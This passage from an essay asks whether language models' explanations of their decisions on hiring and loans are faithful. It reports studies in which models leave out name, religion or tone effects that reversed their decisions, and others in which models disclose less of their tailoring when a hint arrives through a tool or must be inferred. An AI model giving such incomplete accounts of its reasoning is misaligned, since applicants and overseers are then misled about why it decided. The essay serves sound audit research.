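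Models also disclose less in conditions that resemble a real screening system. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models on questions where a cue revealed the user's preferences, such as their politics. They counted how often the models' reasoning disclosed a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All 15 models disclosed this less often when the cue came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure.

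Suppose a screening model can search a recruiter's emails, and the emails suggest that the recruiter prefers younger staff. The model would have to infer this preference from raw material it received through a tool, and models were least open about preferences they inferred this way. An older applicant might then read only that her skills were not quite right for the team.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably objects to all these experiments on the grounds that reasoning can be faithful to the model's behaviour without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to notice a good argument it would otherwise have missed, and the model might then base its decision on that argument. Barez and colleagues accept that the tests can overstate the problem. But someone who wants to contest a decision still needs to know about the hint, because the model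 would have decided differently without it.

A company may be able to detect this influence without relying on the model's account. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the detectors predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as an AI monitor that read all of its reasoning. The detectors need access to that internal activity, which an applicant doesn't have.

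### Two résumés that differ only in the name

Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from decisions about people, so other researchers have tested models on résumés. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each résumé a name and pronouns to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female, then asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

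The models treated demographic groups almost equally when given only a job description. When the researchers added a description of Meta's company culture, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o recommended Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates. The gap disappeared when the models had to write brief reasons before answering, but returned when the prompt limited interviews to the top 10%. Any significant gaps across the experiments favoured Black and female candidates.

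Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where these gaps were 10 to 11 points. Changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision on 63 résumés. Neither race nor sex appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning for any of them.

In one pair, printed in full, the model received the same résumé twice, once from Tamika Williams (she/her) and once from Todd Baker (he/him). According to the prompt, more than 200 people had applied and 20 could have an interview.

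| | Tamika Williams | Todd Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 20 years in IT | More than 20 years in IT |
| Other strengths | Leadership, technical skills, engineering degree, volunteering | Leadership, technical skills, engineering degree, volunteering |
| Military and government background | May have to adapt, but the skills are transferable | May not fit a technology company's culture |
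| Résumé format | Could be more polished | Could be more polished |
| Modern technology | Skills may not match Meta's needs | Not mentioned explicitly |
| Decision | Interview | Reject |

The same conceptual explanation fits both responses. Long experience, leadership and an engineering degree count in a candidate's favour, while a government background, an unpolished résumé and little sign of modern technology count against them. Nora's two lenders could also give her the same reasons for opposite decisions, but those lenders used different weights. Here a single model decided that the weaknesses outweighed the strengths for Baker but not for Williams. A points table with no line for names or pronouns would have given both candidates the same total.

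The reasons would also mislead Baker about what to change. He might reformat his résumé, even though Williams got an interview with the same format. He could not learn this from his own rejection, however honest and detailed it seemed.

This pair alone doesn't prove that the name made the difference, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore count reversals over many pairs. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 pairs get different decisions, 45 favouring the woman and 15 the man. The woman's interview rate is then 3 percentage points higher than the man's. If the reversals were random, they would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand such tests.

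Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a test of this kind on seven models that decided on job, loan and university applications. Another AI model suggested factors that might matter and rewrote each application with and without them. The researchers looked for factors that changed decisions but that the tested model cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision was reversed.

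In the loan test of 2,500 invented applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the reversed cases. In one pair of applicants with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as decisive against one and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

Some of the unmentioned factors had nothing to do with race, sex or religion. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loan applications more often when they were written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. An applicant who wrote casually might learn that her debts were too high and never suspect that her writing style affected the decision. Rewriting the applications may sometimes have changed more than the intended factor, although the researchers used an AI judge to remove many faulty rewrites.

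Models differ in how much they disclose. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant. An auditor can at least use such a statement to decide what to test, but it doesn't prove that the background had no effect.

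In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found gaps in the opposite direction when they asked about pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary and write a short recommendation. Every model's average estimate was about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, but those versions also described the candidate in stereotypically male words such as "decisive". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. The same change rarely had a significant effect on how warm or assertive the candidate sounded in the recommendations.

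A model that favours women for interviews may therefore not favour them when it estimates pay, so an employer has to test each task separately. Such a test can be large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of Black and White candidates for 6,006 real job postings. An applicant cannot run a test like this with only one résumé and one decision.

Removing names would not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to a college that suggested the candidate's race. They did reduce the gaps, usually to less than one point, by finding the patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and sex and setting them to a neutral value.

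### What a model's reasons can still predict

Leaving out an important factor does not make an explanation worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's reasons help an observer predict its other decisions. A model judged, for example, whether an employee was likely to resign, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar employee, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

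gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that outsiders lack, so Sarkar's argument is probably too strong if it means that self-explanations can reveal nothing about the process.

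But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

These results are compatible with the résumé experiments. An explanation that correctly names experience and education will help predict most hiring decisions, even if it leaves out a factor that changes one decision in thirty. Leaving out that factor hardly affects the average accuracy of the predictions, but the factor may have decided an individual applicant's outcome.

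A company can also ask the model what would have changed its decision, and then check the reply. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They had ten older models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, edit each text just enough to reverse their own classification, and then classify the edited version. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When the researchers asked the models to identify the key reasons first, the edits looked more sensible to people but reversed the classification less reliably.

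Before sending Nora a letter, a lender could check a statement about her card use the same way, preferably by running the model several times on the changed application.

### A probability that the model states

A model could also write that Nora has a 12% chance of default, or that it is 90% sure of its decision. It produces these numbers the same way it produces its reasons, by predicting suitable text, even though they look like the empirical explanation she needs. Lender A computed its 11.9% first and refused her because of it, but a language model may write "12%" without having used any such number to decide.

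Some evidence suggests that models can judge their own reliability. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Researchers have the correct answers to the questions, so they can check whether these predictions are calibrated.

That result doesn't apply to decisions about people. Nobody knows yet whether Nora will repay, and a lender that refuses her will never find out. People won't all agree on whether someone deserves an interview. A default rate also depends on the lender's customers, its terms and the economy, so a model can contain a great deal of general information about finance but not this lender's rate.

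A model's accuracy on factual questions can hide errors in its predictions about people. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 950 factual answers and 50 predictions about borrowers, and gets 870 of the answers and 30 of the predictions right. It is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so it is perfectly calibrated at 90% overall, but only 60% of its predictions about borrowers are right. To rely on the stated 90%, a lender would have to test the model on borrowers like Nora whose outcomes the lender already knows.

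Even then, calibration would not settle every objection. Keita and colleagues collected salary estimates that changed with the candidate's apparent sex, though the work history was the same. If employers pay women less for the same work, the lower estimate for a woman might be the more accurate prediction, but an employer that used it to set her salary would perpetuate the pay gap.

A company can get a more informative number by running the decision repeatedly. If a model refuses the same loan application in 55 of 100 runs, the applicant learns that the decision could easily have gone the other way. If it refuses that application 55 times in 100 under one name and 40 times in 100 under another, she has good grounds for a complaint. These counts measure what the model does, regardless of what it writes about itself, but they don't show how many similar applicants would have repaid.

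### The case for an account people can question

Meske and colleagues think that faithful explanations of an algorithm often fail the people who have to use them. A nurse might see that a recommended dose reflects +0.12 for a patient's age and −0.08 for blood pressure, but still not know why the dose makes medical sense. Meske and colleagues propose "explanatory AI", in which a language model draws on knowledge of the subject, adapts to the person and answers follow-up questions. This approach prioritizes a plausible explanation that fits the context over one that closely matches the algorithm.

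This would help with understanding, the first of the three uses of an explanation. Nora could ask what card use means, why lenders care about it, and whether a new card would help. She could ask in her first language and as often as she liked, which no refusal letter allows. The FCA trial also gives the proposal some support, because the people who saw the lender's exact rule were worse at noticing when the rule was bad.

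The direct evidence is more limited. Meske and colleagues based their design on interviews with six nursing staff in Germany and six AI experts and did not test it on consumers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that models' explanations helped people predict what the models would do and made them more confident. That supports the claim about understanding, but the participants were not contesting decisions about themselves.

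A plausible explanation may be worse than none for finding errors. Meske and colleagues want explanations to answer the question "Why does this make sense?", which assumes that the decision does make sense. A language model could give Todd Baker a convincing answer about his rejection, and he would then have less reason to suspect that his name had mattered.

An explanation helps a person change the outcome only to the extent that the figures behind it are accurate. Meske and colleagues allow for a combination that avoids much of this trouble, in which another system decides and the language model explains its output. Lender A's formula would decide, and the language model would receive the applicant's 11.9%, the 10% cut-off and the 8.3% she would have without high card use. If she asked about paying off half her balance, software would run the lender's formula for that case and pass the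 result to the language model. The lender could then check every number in the reply against its own calculation.

Sarkar suggests that a chatbot should tell people it can't explain its own behaviour, and offer arguments for and against its answer instead. In Baker's case, the arguments in his favour would have included 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and a record of leadership. They would not have revealed that his name mattered, but he could have put them to a human reviewer.
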